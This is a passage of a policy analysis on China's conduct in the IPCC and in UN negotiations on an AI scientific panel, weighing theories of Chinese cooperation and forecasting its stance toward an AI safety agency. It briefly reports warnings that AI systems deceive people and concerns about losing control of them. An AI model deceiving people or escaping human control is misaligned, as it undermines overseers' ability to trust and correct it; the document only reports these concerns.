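| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Saudi Arabia and India, which proposed the dates in option 3, say a compressed schedule would shut out scientists and officials from developing countries. Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, told Reuters that a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). Scientists in poorer countries find it harder to publish in time and to take unpaid leave for IPCC work. But the group of least developed countries wants the reports in time for the stocktake, and Zambia suggested avoiding overlapping reviews and giving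 poorer countries more support.

In August 2024, China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and India were among the leading opponents of the faster timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment report, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. China objected again when it hosted the next session in Hangzhou in early 2025, according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*, and in Lima that October, according to the research institute Climate Analytics (2025).

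China's position on the IPCC's schedule is less clear in late 2026. Before the October session in Addis Ababa, Reuters still listed China among the states pressing for more time. But Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), citing the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, lists eight states that supported 2029 dates at that session, and China is not one of them. At COP31 in November, China backed Kenya's request for more time and resources, while Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed the 2028 date outright, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026).

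China may have softened its position because it was considering a bid to host the 2028 conference after India withdrew, as ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) reported. A host would find it awkward to have delayed the science its own conference needed. China may instead have left the argument to others, and the evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

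At Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth session in a row to agree on a timetable, and they also left the budget unsettled. They approved funds for 2027 in an online session on 4 December but put off the timetable until March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The states that wanted a later date may therefore get one without persuading anyone, because each failure to decide leaves less time.

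## Negotiating on AI at the United Nations since 2024

When UN members began to design a scientific panel on AI in 2025, the G77 and China proposed to model it on the IPCC, with a plenary of governments overseeing the scientists. The final design has no such plenary, and the panel can publish its findings without any government's approval. China supported the panel anyway. The United States, which two years earlier had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, voted against appointing the panel's members.

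### Two resolutions in 2024

The General Assembly adopted the American resolution on 21 March 2024 and a Chinese one on 1 July, both without a vote. Neither is binding. China was one of more than 120 states that co-sponsored the American text, and the United States supported the Chinese one, as ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported.

The American resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It encouraged governments and companies to look for risks before deploying a system, and asked them not to use systems that could not be operated in line with human rights law. It described the danger mildly, saying in a passage quoted by Natorski (2025) in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the improper or malicious use of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". China had already signed stronger wording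 outside the UN. The declaration of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced systems.

China's resolution focused on the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" covering AI from design to use. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, told reporters that American sanctions did not foster such an environment. The resolution thus gave China an argument against restrictions on its own access to technology.

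Both resolutions dealt only with civilian AI. Fu said the military side was also very important and pointed to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Neither text limited what developers may build or gave any body the power to check on them. Governments negotiated the wording in private, so the adopted texts do not show what either sponsor conceded.

Each sponsor also set up a "group of friends", an informal club of UN missions that promotes a subject. The United States and Morocco led one on AI for sustainable development, and China and Zambia started another on AI capacity-building in December 2024. The subjects overlap, so a government could join both without taking sides.

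China has used its group to promote a UN role in AI. At a group event in May 2025, Fu pledged support for the UN's central role, according to China Daily (2025). A year later, China urged the group to advance the UN's new AI bodies so that AI would not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported. The group cannot adopt decisions, but it lets China regularly address governments whose votes and co-sponsorship China may need.

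### What the Global Digital Compact left open

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they committed to creating an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. They still had to decide who would choose the scientists, how much control governments would have over them, and what the Dialogue could produce. Costa Rica and Spain led talks on these questions from January to August 2025.

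China negotiated mainly through the G77 and China. Iraq read out the group's statements, and Kenya negotiated on the group's behalf. The group speaks for 134 developing countries, so its statements record a position that China accepted, which may differ from what China would have asked for alone.

In January 2025 the Group of 77 called for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" that would keep states' priorities at the centre of the Dialogue (Group of 77, 2025). In February it proposed an IPCC-style structure in which government representatives would form the plenary and elect a bureau, while independent scientists would contribute through working groups. In March it "strongly" rejected a suggestion from Costa Rica and Spain to have a selection committee oversee nominations.

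The group did not ask for governments to approve reports line by line, as they do at the IPCC, but a plenary with authority over the panel would have given governments a place to demand it.

Developing countries had other reasons to want a say. Few of them build advanced AI, and if experts had chosen one another, they might have picked mostly people from universities and companies in a few rich states. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that independence had been contentious because poorer countries know what it means to depend on systems they cannot inspect, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

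The G77 and China also wanted the panel and the Dialogue to focus on sustainable development. They asked for fellowships and training, and for a Dialogue that would lead to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. But they listed "voluntary commitments" among the subjects for the Dialogue's government track and did not ask for binding rules.

### How the drafts changed

The table compares seven versions of the text. The entries for March and May come from a business group's comments and two summaries by the civil society alliance CADE, *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

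| Draft, 2025 | The panel's task | Who chooses the scientists | What the Dialogue leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, outline | Assess opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; scan the horizon; give early warnings | A selection committee oversees open nominations | Non-binding outputs |
| 19 March, zero draft | Assess opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
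| 15 May, revision 1 | Summarise existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts | A committee of 20, half of them nominated by states, appoints 40 | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| 4 June, revision 2 | The same, in a "non-prescriptive" report | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names; the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| 24 June, revision 3 | Unchanged | Unchanged | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
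| 17 July, revision 4 | Unchanged | Unchanged | A negotiated declaration |
| 26 August, final | Unchanged | Unchanged | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

The panel's safety mandate became weaker over successive drafts. The United Nations' outline, *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), would have had the panel "offer early warnings" on fast-moving technologies. Three weeks later, the zero draft omitted that task, according to the text reproduced in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments (ICC, 2025). By May, the word "capabilities" had also been removed, and the panel's job had become to summarise existing research.

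The published drafts do not show who asked for these cuts. Public statements by the G77 and China suggest that the group did not want them. In February it asked for annual reports on AI capabilities and risks, and wanted the panel to be able to commission its own studies. On 14 March, five days before the early warnings were cut, it listed its objections to the outline, and the early warnings were not among them. This does not rule out China, because the group also said it would send more specific proposals privately, and China's own view may have differed from the group's.

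Other provisions became stronger as the talks went on. Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the third revision required them to. That revision also expanded a two-word reference to "capacity gaps" into a passage about training and high-performance computing, and made open-source AI models a subject for the Dialogue. China promotes open-source AI, but this addition would appeal to any country that cannot afford to build its own models.

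The negotiators also strengthened the exclusion of military AI. The Compact had already limited its commitments to the non-military domain. In June the negotiators added that the resolution did not cover developing or using AI for military purposes, and the fourth revision applied this limit to all the work of the panel and the Dialogue. The drafts do not show who wanted the exclusion, and several military powers had reason to want it. According to Fudan University, a Chinese representative has said that the UN should play an "appropriate role" on military AI and that weapons should always remain under human control. China has not proposed giving that role to the panel.

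Negotiators added the plenary of governments to the draft in May and removed it in June. The European Union later said that it had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence, so it was probably among those who opposed the plenary. The G77 and China kept a smaller role for governments in choosing the scientists. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates whom states nominate, and the Assembly appoints the members. But the panel elects its own co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

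Civil society groups were unhappy for different reasons. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written after the second revision, questioned whether the new bodies would promote AI governance based on human rights.

The G77 and China lost another argument in the last weeks, over what the Dialogue should produce. They wanted a clear outcome, and the July draft provided for negotiations on a declaration, but the final text replaced these with consultations on "common understandings". If this was dilution, it went against the wishes of China's own negotiating group.

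The Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq said that the G77 and China had shown "considerable flexibility" but had kept their core priorities, above all capacity-building, according to the Group of 77. That morning, the United States forced a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, but it did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution.

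### The vote on the panel's members

The United States asked for a vote on 12 February 2026, when the Secretary-General presented his list of 40 scientists. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Another 72 states did not vote, so the margin overstates how widely governments backed the panel.

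The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

China voted for the list, as did Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. It had little reason to object, since the list included two Chinese scientists, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, the most the resolution allows of any one nationality, according to Li's *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (2026). China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, but it did not ask again for a plenary.

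Under a consensus rule, the American objection could have kept the panel from starting work.

### The preliminary report

The panel had less than five months to produce its first report, and no one dissented from it. The panel set its own rules for handling disagreement. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who is its other co-chair, told the Assembly in June that each member could review the finished text and record a dissent, but that nobody could veto it.

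Ressa said that needing agreement had a drawback, because 40 people who must agree "build toward the center". She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that the differences between nations were not the hardest part, and that scientists from every region agreed on most issues. Since all 40 had to agree, the two Chinese members let the text pass, but they serve in a personal capacity, so this does not commit their government.

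Before the report appeared, Uruguay asked on behalf of the G77 and China whether it would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", including for developing countries. The group also wanted advice on financing, technology transfer and intellectual property barriers. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would quickly politicise it. India, which belongs to the G77, also warned against prescribing policy, and asked the panel to give as much attention to AI's benefits for poor countries as to its risks. Developing countries thus commonly share China's preference for making development, rather than safety, the main subject.

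The panel published the report on 1 July 2026. It covered seven subjects, including AI's progress and likely direction, the economy, security and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The negotiators had removed "capabilities" from the panel's mandate, but the scientists still assessed them. Bengio said that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems was growing, and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. The report does not oblige governments to act on its findings.

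### China's case for a UN role

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and asked it to focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He spoke in a session on the gap between rich and poor countries, which partly explains why he said little about safety.

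Other Chinese statements had much the same emphasis. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked governments to resist "overstretching" the concept of national security, a complaint China often makes about American technology restrictions. He also proposed building a global framework and standards that enjoy "broad consensus" (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

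Fu was asked about regulation at a briefing on 31 July 2026, two weeks after China launched its own intergovernmental AI organisation. His answer, as China Daily reported it, was one that many Western ministers would also give. He said that too much regulation would stifle innovation, but that giving companies free rein could expose societies to AI's dangers.

On 23 September 2026 Fu told the Security Council that countries should combine development with security. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he said that every state may choose its AI technologies and suppliers based on its needs and market principles. He also called for more open-source technology. In these speeches China mainly called for restraint by other governments, which should not block trade in AI or press countries to avoid Chinese products. It did not name any kind of AI system that developers should not build,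 or any check that it would accept on its own companies.

China has nevertheless consistently supported a UN role, even after the loss of the government plenary. American policy changed more. Under President Biden, the United States sponsored a UN resolution on AI, supported China's resolution and accepted the Compact. In September 2025 the Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to take central control of AI. Five months later, the United States voted against the panel's members.

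China and the United States were closer on binding limits. Their 2024 resolutions were both voluntary, and neither government proposed at any of these stages that the UN restrict or inspect AI developers. The European Union, which defended the panel's independence most strongly, noted in June 2026 that the panel would not set rules or enforce standards.

The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments on the "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will inform the review of the Compact. China could propose limits on dangerous systems at the Dialogue without waiting for a new agency, and other governments could see whether it does.

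## Whether China absorbed norms or adapted its strategy

China signed a nuclear test ban that its army disliked, accepted international review of its emissions after years of resistance, and supported a UN panel on AI without the government plenary its negotiating group had wanted. Scholars disagree about why China cooperates in cases like these. Some point to socialization, in which a state comes to accept an institution's norms by taking part in it. Others see strategic adaptation, in which a state keeps its aims but changes its conduct because its incentives have changed. If socialization is the cause, China should grow more cooperative the longer it belongs to a body, whereas strategic cooperation should last only as long as the incentives for it do.

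### Johnston's case for socialization

*Social States* (Johnston, 2007) makes the most detailed argument for socialization. It studies Chinese diplomats in arms control and Asian security bodies between 1980 and 2000. Johnston chose China as a hard case because its leaders had inherited from the Mao era a view of world politics as a contest for power, and he judged that the agreements they joined did nothing to increase China's relative power. He described three mechanisms of socialization, which were mimicking, social influence and persuasion.

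Mimicking occurs when a newcomer copies the other members because it does not yet know how the group works. After China joined the Conference on Disarmament around 1980, its foreign ministry built up a group of arms control specialists like those of other members. Ambrosetti (2010), in a French review of *Social States*, writes that these specialists competed with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment for control of policy. As the negotiations became faster and more technical, the specialists' knowledge gave them the lead in coordinating policy between ministries. They learned to write working papers and argue technical points instead of making political speeches. This work gave them a professional interest in China's continued participation, whether or not they believed in disarmament.

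Social influence occurs when a state acts to win approval or avoid disapproval, without changing its mind about the merits. Johnston's examples are the test ban and the 1996 revision of the landmine rules in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which set standards meant to make mines less deadly to civilians. Both went against the interests of the Chinese army, which wanted to complete its nuclear programme and earned money from selling mines. China's diplomats sought compromises that would spare the country condemnation, especially after non-Western governments had criticised its nuclear tests.

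Persuasion occurs when officials adopt new beliefs about what works or what is right. Johnston finds it in the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Southeast Asian states discuss security with outside powers. He argues that Chinese officials came to believe through the forum that countries in the region did not have to treat security as a struggle of each against all.

Of the three, only persuasion means that China accepted the norm itself. A government that acts under social influence may change course once nobody is watching, and diplomats who have learned an institution's procedures can use them to obstruct it.

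Johnston also examined cases where social influence failed, including China's refusal to sign the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and its resistance to criticism of its human rights record. Ambrosetti argues that pressure over landmines was weak partly because campaigners and sympathetic governments had negotiated the treaty outside the usual diplomatic forums. This fits the idea of social influence, since a state has less reason to care about criticism from a group whose approval it does not seek.

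Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews with Chinese and foreign practitioners, but Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that they were anonymous and took place between 1996 and 2001, so they do not cover Xi Jinping's China. Johnston's evidence of persuasion also comes partly from official speeches and media coverage, which a government can shape for effect. Ambrosetti doubts that reputation and material power are as separate as Johnston's argument requires, because a good reputation can bring a state resources, and the disapproval it suffers may reflect pressure from stronger states.

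Ann Kent, an Australian scholar, studied China's compliance by distinguishing between joining a treaty, reporting on it as required, and changing law and practice at home. A state can do the first without the last, so a long list of ratified treaties is weak evidence that it has absorbed their norms. China has often accepted the early steps more readily than the later ones. Kent found that taking part in international organisations had generally improved China's compliance, but much less on human rights.

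### Doshi's case for blunting

Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, explains China's entry into some of the same bodies very differently. Doshi, who later served in the Biden administration, compiled a database of Communist Party texts, including senior officials' memoirs and daily records. He argues that China has tried since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States, first in Asia and later worldwide, and that its methods changed when its leaders' view of American power changed.

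From 1989 to 2008 China aimed to blunt American power. The Tiananmen Square massacre, the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union led Chinese leaders to see the United States as their main adversary. China had until then opposed joining regional organisations, but it now entered the ASEAN Regional Forum and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum because it feared Washington would use them to build a liberal regional order, or even an Asian NATO. Once inside, it stalled their development and used their rules to limit American freedom of action. It also hoped taking part would reassure neighbours who might otherwise join an American-led coalition against it.

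The 2008 financial crisis convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was weakening, and China began launching its own institutions, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Doshi dates a third, global phase of China's strategy from 2016, after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election.

Johnston and Doshi therefore disagree about the ASEAN Regional Forum, perhaps partly because they studied different people. Johnston interviewed diplomats, while Doshi read the leadership's papers, and diplomats may have come to value a forum that their leaders had entered for defensive reasons. To judge whether China absorbed the forum's norms, its behavior inside the forum is better evidence than its reasons for joining. China helped delay the members' planned move from confidence-building to preventing conflicts, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been persuaded of those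 norms. But several Southeast Asian members also preferred a forum that moved slowly and did not interfere with sovereignty, so China was not solely responsible for the delay.

Doshi's argument about blunting concerns regional bodies, but his dates can also be tested against China's conduct at the UN. If leaders' views of American power drove China's policy in every field, its conduct should have changed around 2008 and 2016. Instead, China cast more vetoes after 2011, in response to the intervention in Libya, and made its main climate concessions in 2014 and 2015. Doshi also cites sceptics such as Wang Jisi of Peking University, who thinks no single strategy could cover all of China's interests.

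### When China invests, accepts or holds up

Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016), in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, explain why China builds up some international arrangements, leaves others to do the work in some, and threatens a few. They attribute the variation to China's outside options on each issue, meaning how well it would do without the arrangement, and to whether the arrangement needs China. They do not assume that China is cooperative or hostile by nature.

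| Would China do well without it? | Does it need China? | What China should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Invest in it |
| Yes | No | Accept it and let others carry the cost |
| Yes | Yes | Hold up its support to win concessions |

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to China. If China would get 9 without it, China would lose only 1 by leaving, so other governments will believe a threat to leave. They will offer something to keep China in if the agreement would collapse without it. If China would get only 2 without the agreement, it would lose 8 by leaving. Few governments would then believe the threat, and China would do better to help the agreement succeed.

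According to the summary of Kastner and colleagues' later book, reproduced in the Graduate Institute's *E-book of the Week* (2020), the deciding factor is the balance between the outside options of the rising power and those of the established powers. If the United States could also do well without an agreement, it would have less reason to make concessions to win China's consent.

The book *China's strategic multilateralism* (2019) describes China as moving "from accept to hold-up" on global finance but "from hold-up to invest" on climate change. These opposite movements are hard to reconcile with either the view that membership makes China steadily more cooperative or the view that China becomes more obstructive as it grows stronger.

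The weakness of this approach is that outside options are hard to measure. An analyst who sees China investing in an agreement can conclude that its outside options must have been poor, and the theory then explains every outcome. To avoid this, the analyst has to estimate China's outside options before looking at what it did.

### Domestic politics and status

The political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace explain China's conduct by how central an issue is to the Communist Party's rule and how much domestic interests differ over it. Foreign pressure should achieve little on an issue that is central and provokes little disagreement, such as Taiwan. Where ministries, provinces and companies want different things, other governments have a better chance of strengthening the side that favours agreement. The quarrel between diplomats and the army over arms control is as consistent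 with this view as with Johnston's.

Courtney Fung explains China's votes on UN interventions by its wish for status among both the great powers and the developing countries. China finds it hardest to resist when both groups want the same thing. In March 2011, for example, the Arab League and two other regional organisations favoured a no-fly zone over Libya, as did the United States, Britain and France, and China abstained instead of using its veto.

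China's later conduct is harder to explain by status alone. According to *Reining in a liberal UN* (Foot 2024), Beijing came to see the abstention as a serious mistake after Gaddafi's overthrow. It became less willing to follow regional opinion and kept vetoing resolutions on Syria despite criticism at home and abroad. China had become less cooperative because of what it learned in the Security Council.

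### How far China has changed the UN

China can also change the other participants in the institutions it joins. Olson points out that Johnston's book examines how institutions changed China but not how the other participants changed. Foot asked whether China had turned the UN away from protecting individuals and back towards protecting states, and concluded that it had succeeded only in part.

China has had the most effect through its veto and the threat of using it, and has much less influence over the UN's routine work on peace and security. When Foot wrote, France, Britain and the United States held the senior posts for peacekeeping, humanitarian affairs and political affairs. In 2023 the same three countries also drafted most Security Council resolutions, with the United States leading on 12 subjects, Britain on 10 and France on 6. China's own trust fund helped pay for a report that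 called for a more forceful response to attacks on peacekeepers, a recommendation China rejected.

China has had more success when many states already agreed with it. In March 2020 it drafted a resolution on the safety of peacekeepers. The Security Council adopted it unanimously because countries that send troops had long wanted more attention to the subject. In August 2022, as Council president, China promoted its Global Security Initiative, a set of principles that puts the security of states first. Most speakers other than Russia kept closer to the UN's usual language.

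Foot and Haug find that China also wants governments, rather than UN staff, to control what the organisation does. One sign is that UN agencies could spend only 2 per cent of China's total UN funding in 2023, about $40.5 million, as they saw fit, compared with 20 per cent of Britain's and 10 per cent of Germany's. The American figure was 5 per cent, and the Trump administration also prefers a less independent UN. China's preference is therefore not unusual for a great power, but after more than 50 years of membership China has not adopted the more liberal view of what the UN should be.

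### Cases where demands and interests diverge

Everyone in this debate expects China to follow rules that suit it. Only cases in which an institution asks China for something it would otherwise refuse can show whether China absorbed norms or adapted its strategy.

| Explanation | What China should do when a body's demands conflict with its interests |
|---|---|
| Persuasion (Johnston) | Comply, even at a cost and when nobody is watching |
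| Social influence (Johnston) and status (Fung) | Comply if refusing would bring criticism from states whose approval it wants |
| Blunting (Doshi) | Stay in the body but slow it down, above all where the United States would gain |
| Outside options (Kastner and colleagues) | Demand concessions if it could manage without the body and the body needs it; otherwise go along |
| Domestic politics (Weiss and Wallace) | Refuse where the Party's rule is at stake; elsewhere follow the domestic interests that prevail |

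The table omits mimicking because mimicking concerns procedure, which is little help in predicting what China will do when a rule hurts its interests. Social influence is closer to strategic adaptation than it first appears, since a government that complies to protect its reputation is weighing the damage from not complying. The sharpest disagreement is therefore over persuasion.

These tests work only if the analyst can say in advance what China's interests were. Otherwise, the analyst can explain any costly act of compliance by saying that China must have wanted the reputation. The test ban is a useful case because the army's reluctance shows that part of the Chinese state saw signing as a loss.

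Foot describes a case that counts against the view that China absorbed norms. In 2008 China backed a Security Council resolution stating that rape can be a war crime, and in 2013 it voted for another that covered accountability for sexual violence in war. By 2019 it was working with Russia against a German draft on the same subject, and their rival text left out any role for the International Criminal Court. Germany made fairly mild concessions and the Council adopted its resolution, but China and Russia abstained, making it the first resolution on women in armed conflict since 2000 not adopted unanimously. Some supporters then decided to propose no new texts, for fear of getting weaker ones. If China had absorbed the norm in 2008, it would have had less reason to resist its application in 2019.

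China's conduct on North Korea also changed, from supporting sanctions on the country's weapons programme until 2017 to vetoing a draft resolution in May 2022. Foot attributes the veto partly to the draft's linking of weapons and human rights, which fits China's dislike of outside judgements on how governments treat their people. Worsening relations with the United States over the same years could also explain the veto.

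The test ban is the strongest evidence for social influence, because China signed under criticism from developing countries and accepted a limit its army did not want. But it signed only after completing its last series of tests and winning a higher threshold for inspections, so its conduct also fits the hold-up strategy that Kastner and colleagues describe.

China's acceptance of the Paris Agreement looks more like strategic adaptation than absorption of norms, because its economic interests had changed first. Outside options less clearly explain the change, because China's growing share of emissions also made it more necessary to any agreement, which should have encouraged it to hold out for more.

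China's outbreak reporting is evidence against the view that it was persuaded by international norms. It had accepted a duty to notify the WHO of outbreaks, yet it withheld information in January 2020, when disclosure became damaging. Domestic politics explains this best, though outsiders cannot tell how much officials were hiding from foreigners and how much from their own superiors.

The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons do not help to distinguish between the explanations, because Russia's objections meant that China did not have to decide whether to accept a protocol.

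## Whether the same conduct would appear in an AI safety agency

Some observers expect China to obstruct an AI safety agency, and others expect it to take part constructively. Still others think its conduct would depend on what the agency asked of it.

### The case for each forecast

The best support for expecting obstruction comes from Doshi's account of Asia's regional bodies, which China joined partly to stop the United States from building them up. An agency with power over AI developers would give China a stronger motive, because AI matters far more to military and economic strength than a regional discussion forum does. Obstruction would also be easy, because China could insist on consensus when the founders write the statute and then stay silent while another government objects.

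Some American officials share a similar distrust. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, argued in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

But Doshi did not write about AI, and China's conduct on AI at the UN fits his argument poorly. In February 2026 China voted for the scientific panel instead of joining the United States in voting against it. China gave up little by doing so, since the panel cannot oblige it to do anything.

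MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) makes the fullest case for expecting China to participate constructively. MIRI, an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists. It concluded that China has signalled willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017.

Beijing similarly describes itself as a government that asks for global rules. In July 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That October the foreign ministry supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for monitoring and early warning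 systems.

The American position makes this account more persuasive. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that President Trump said at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

MIRI chose its quotations to show China's willingness, and it has an interest in finding governments that might agree to a halt. None of the statements it quotes offers outsiders access to a Chinese laboratory. Xi also asked for a "consensus-based" framework. He may only have meant one with wide support, but making decisions by consensus would give China a veto.

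Kastner and colleagues argue that China's conduct varies by issue with its outside options, and Weiss and Wallace argue that it varies with domestic politics. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) offer evidence of this variation on AI in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found that China wanted a voice in international discussions of AI risk but had not imposed binding safety requirements on its own developers. On that evidence, China would readily join an agency but resist duties that fell on its companies.

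This third view accounts for more of the record than the other two, but it can also explain almost any outcome after the fact. To be useful, it has to predict which tasks China would accept.

### Three tasks and their precedents

An AI safety agency might assess the science, write standards or check compliance. The table compares each task with its nearest precedent. The ratings are judgements based on the record.

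| | Scientific assessment | Standards | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest precedent | Climate panel (IPCC); UN AI panel | ITU | IAEA; nuclear test ban |
| Closeness to the Party's hold on power | Low, unless findings cover surveillance or censorship | Low to moderate | High |
| Intrusiveness | Low; scientists use published research | Low; standards are voluntary | High; inspectors would need access to models and data centres |
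| Need for the United States to accept the same terms | Low | Moderate | High |
| Taiwan question | Minor if scientists serve as individuals | Moderate; Taiwan's chipmakers have expertise | High if inspectors track chips |
| Commercial stakes | Moderate | High | High |
| Likely Chinese conduct | Take part, and edit texts if governments approve them | Submit many proposals that suit Chinese companies | Bargain over access and over who can order an inspection |

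China would probably accept scientific assessment most easily. The main risk is that governments would have to approve the text line by line, as at the IPCC. Even without that requirement, China might contest some findings. It promotes open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. If the agency's scientists concluded that releasing powerful models this way was dangerous, they would be criticising both a Chinese industry and a Chinese diplomatic programme.

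China's record at the ITU suggests that it would take an active part in setting standards, with industrial motives. A network standard such as New IP could create demand for Huawei's equipment, but a safety standard mostly adds costs for companies that build AI models. Chinese companies might therefore press for tests that their models can pass cheaply. Even if China made many proposals, that would not show it wanted strict rules.

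The record on verification gives the most cause for concern. China has admitted hundreds of inspectors to declared civilian plants, but it has fought over inspections that another government could trigger. It would probably accept scheduled visits to listed commercial laboratories if American laboratories received them too. But it would probably refuse access to military projects and demand a large majority vote before inspectors could follow up a rival's accusation.

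### Where AI breaks the comparison

The comparison with the IAEA probably overstates how much access China would allow an AI safety agency. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours. China's voluntary offer to the IAEA works because a country can keep its civilian reactors apart from its weapons plants, so opening a power station reveals little about warheads. An AI model can serve both a bank and an army, so opening a leading AI laboratory might reveal a good deal about military capability. The same reasoning applies to American laboratories.

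The equipment is also easier to use remotely. AsiaOne reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. An inspector who visited only sites in China could miss a model that a Chinese company had trained in another country.

In an AI safety agency, China could bargain for access to chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, while the United States restricts what AI hardware China can buy. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few because it was building its own. China's complaints about a discriminatory "business environment" suggest that it might offer inspections in exchange for fewer restrictions,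 but that exchange will be worth less to Beijing if Chinese chipmakers catch up.

Taiwan would matter more to an AI safety agency than to most UN bodies, because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. An agency that monitored computing power would want those factories' sales records. The IAEA is a possible model, since it applies safeguards in Taiwan, which is not a member. China tolerates that arrangement, which does not treat Taiwan as a state, but would probably veto a Taiwanese seat.

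American conduct has also changed. China made its largest climate concessions alongside a US government that wanted an agreement, and it signed the test ban treaty under pressure from many sides. If China joined an AI safety agency now, it would face no such pressure from Washington and could blame the United States for any failure.

### China's AI safety institute and its own organisation

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues report that it launched at an event beside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although MIRI dates its founding to June. It is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

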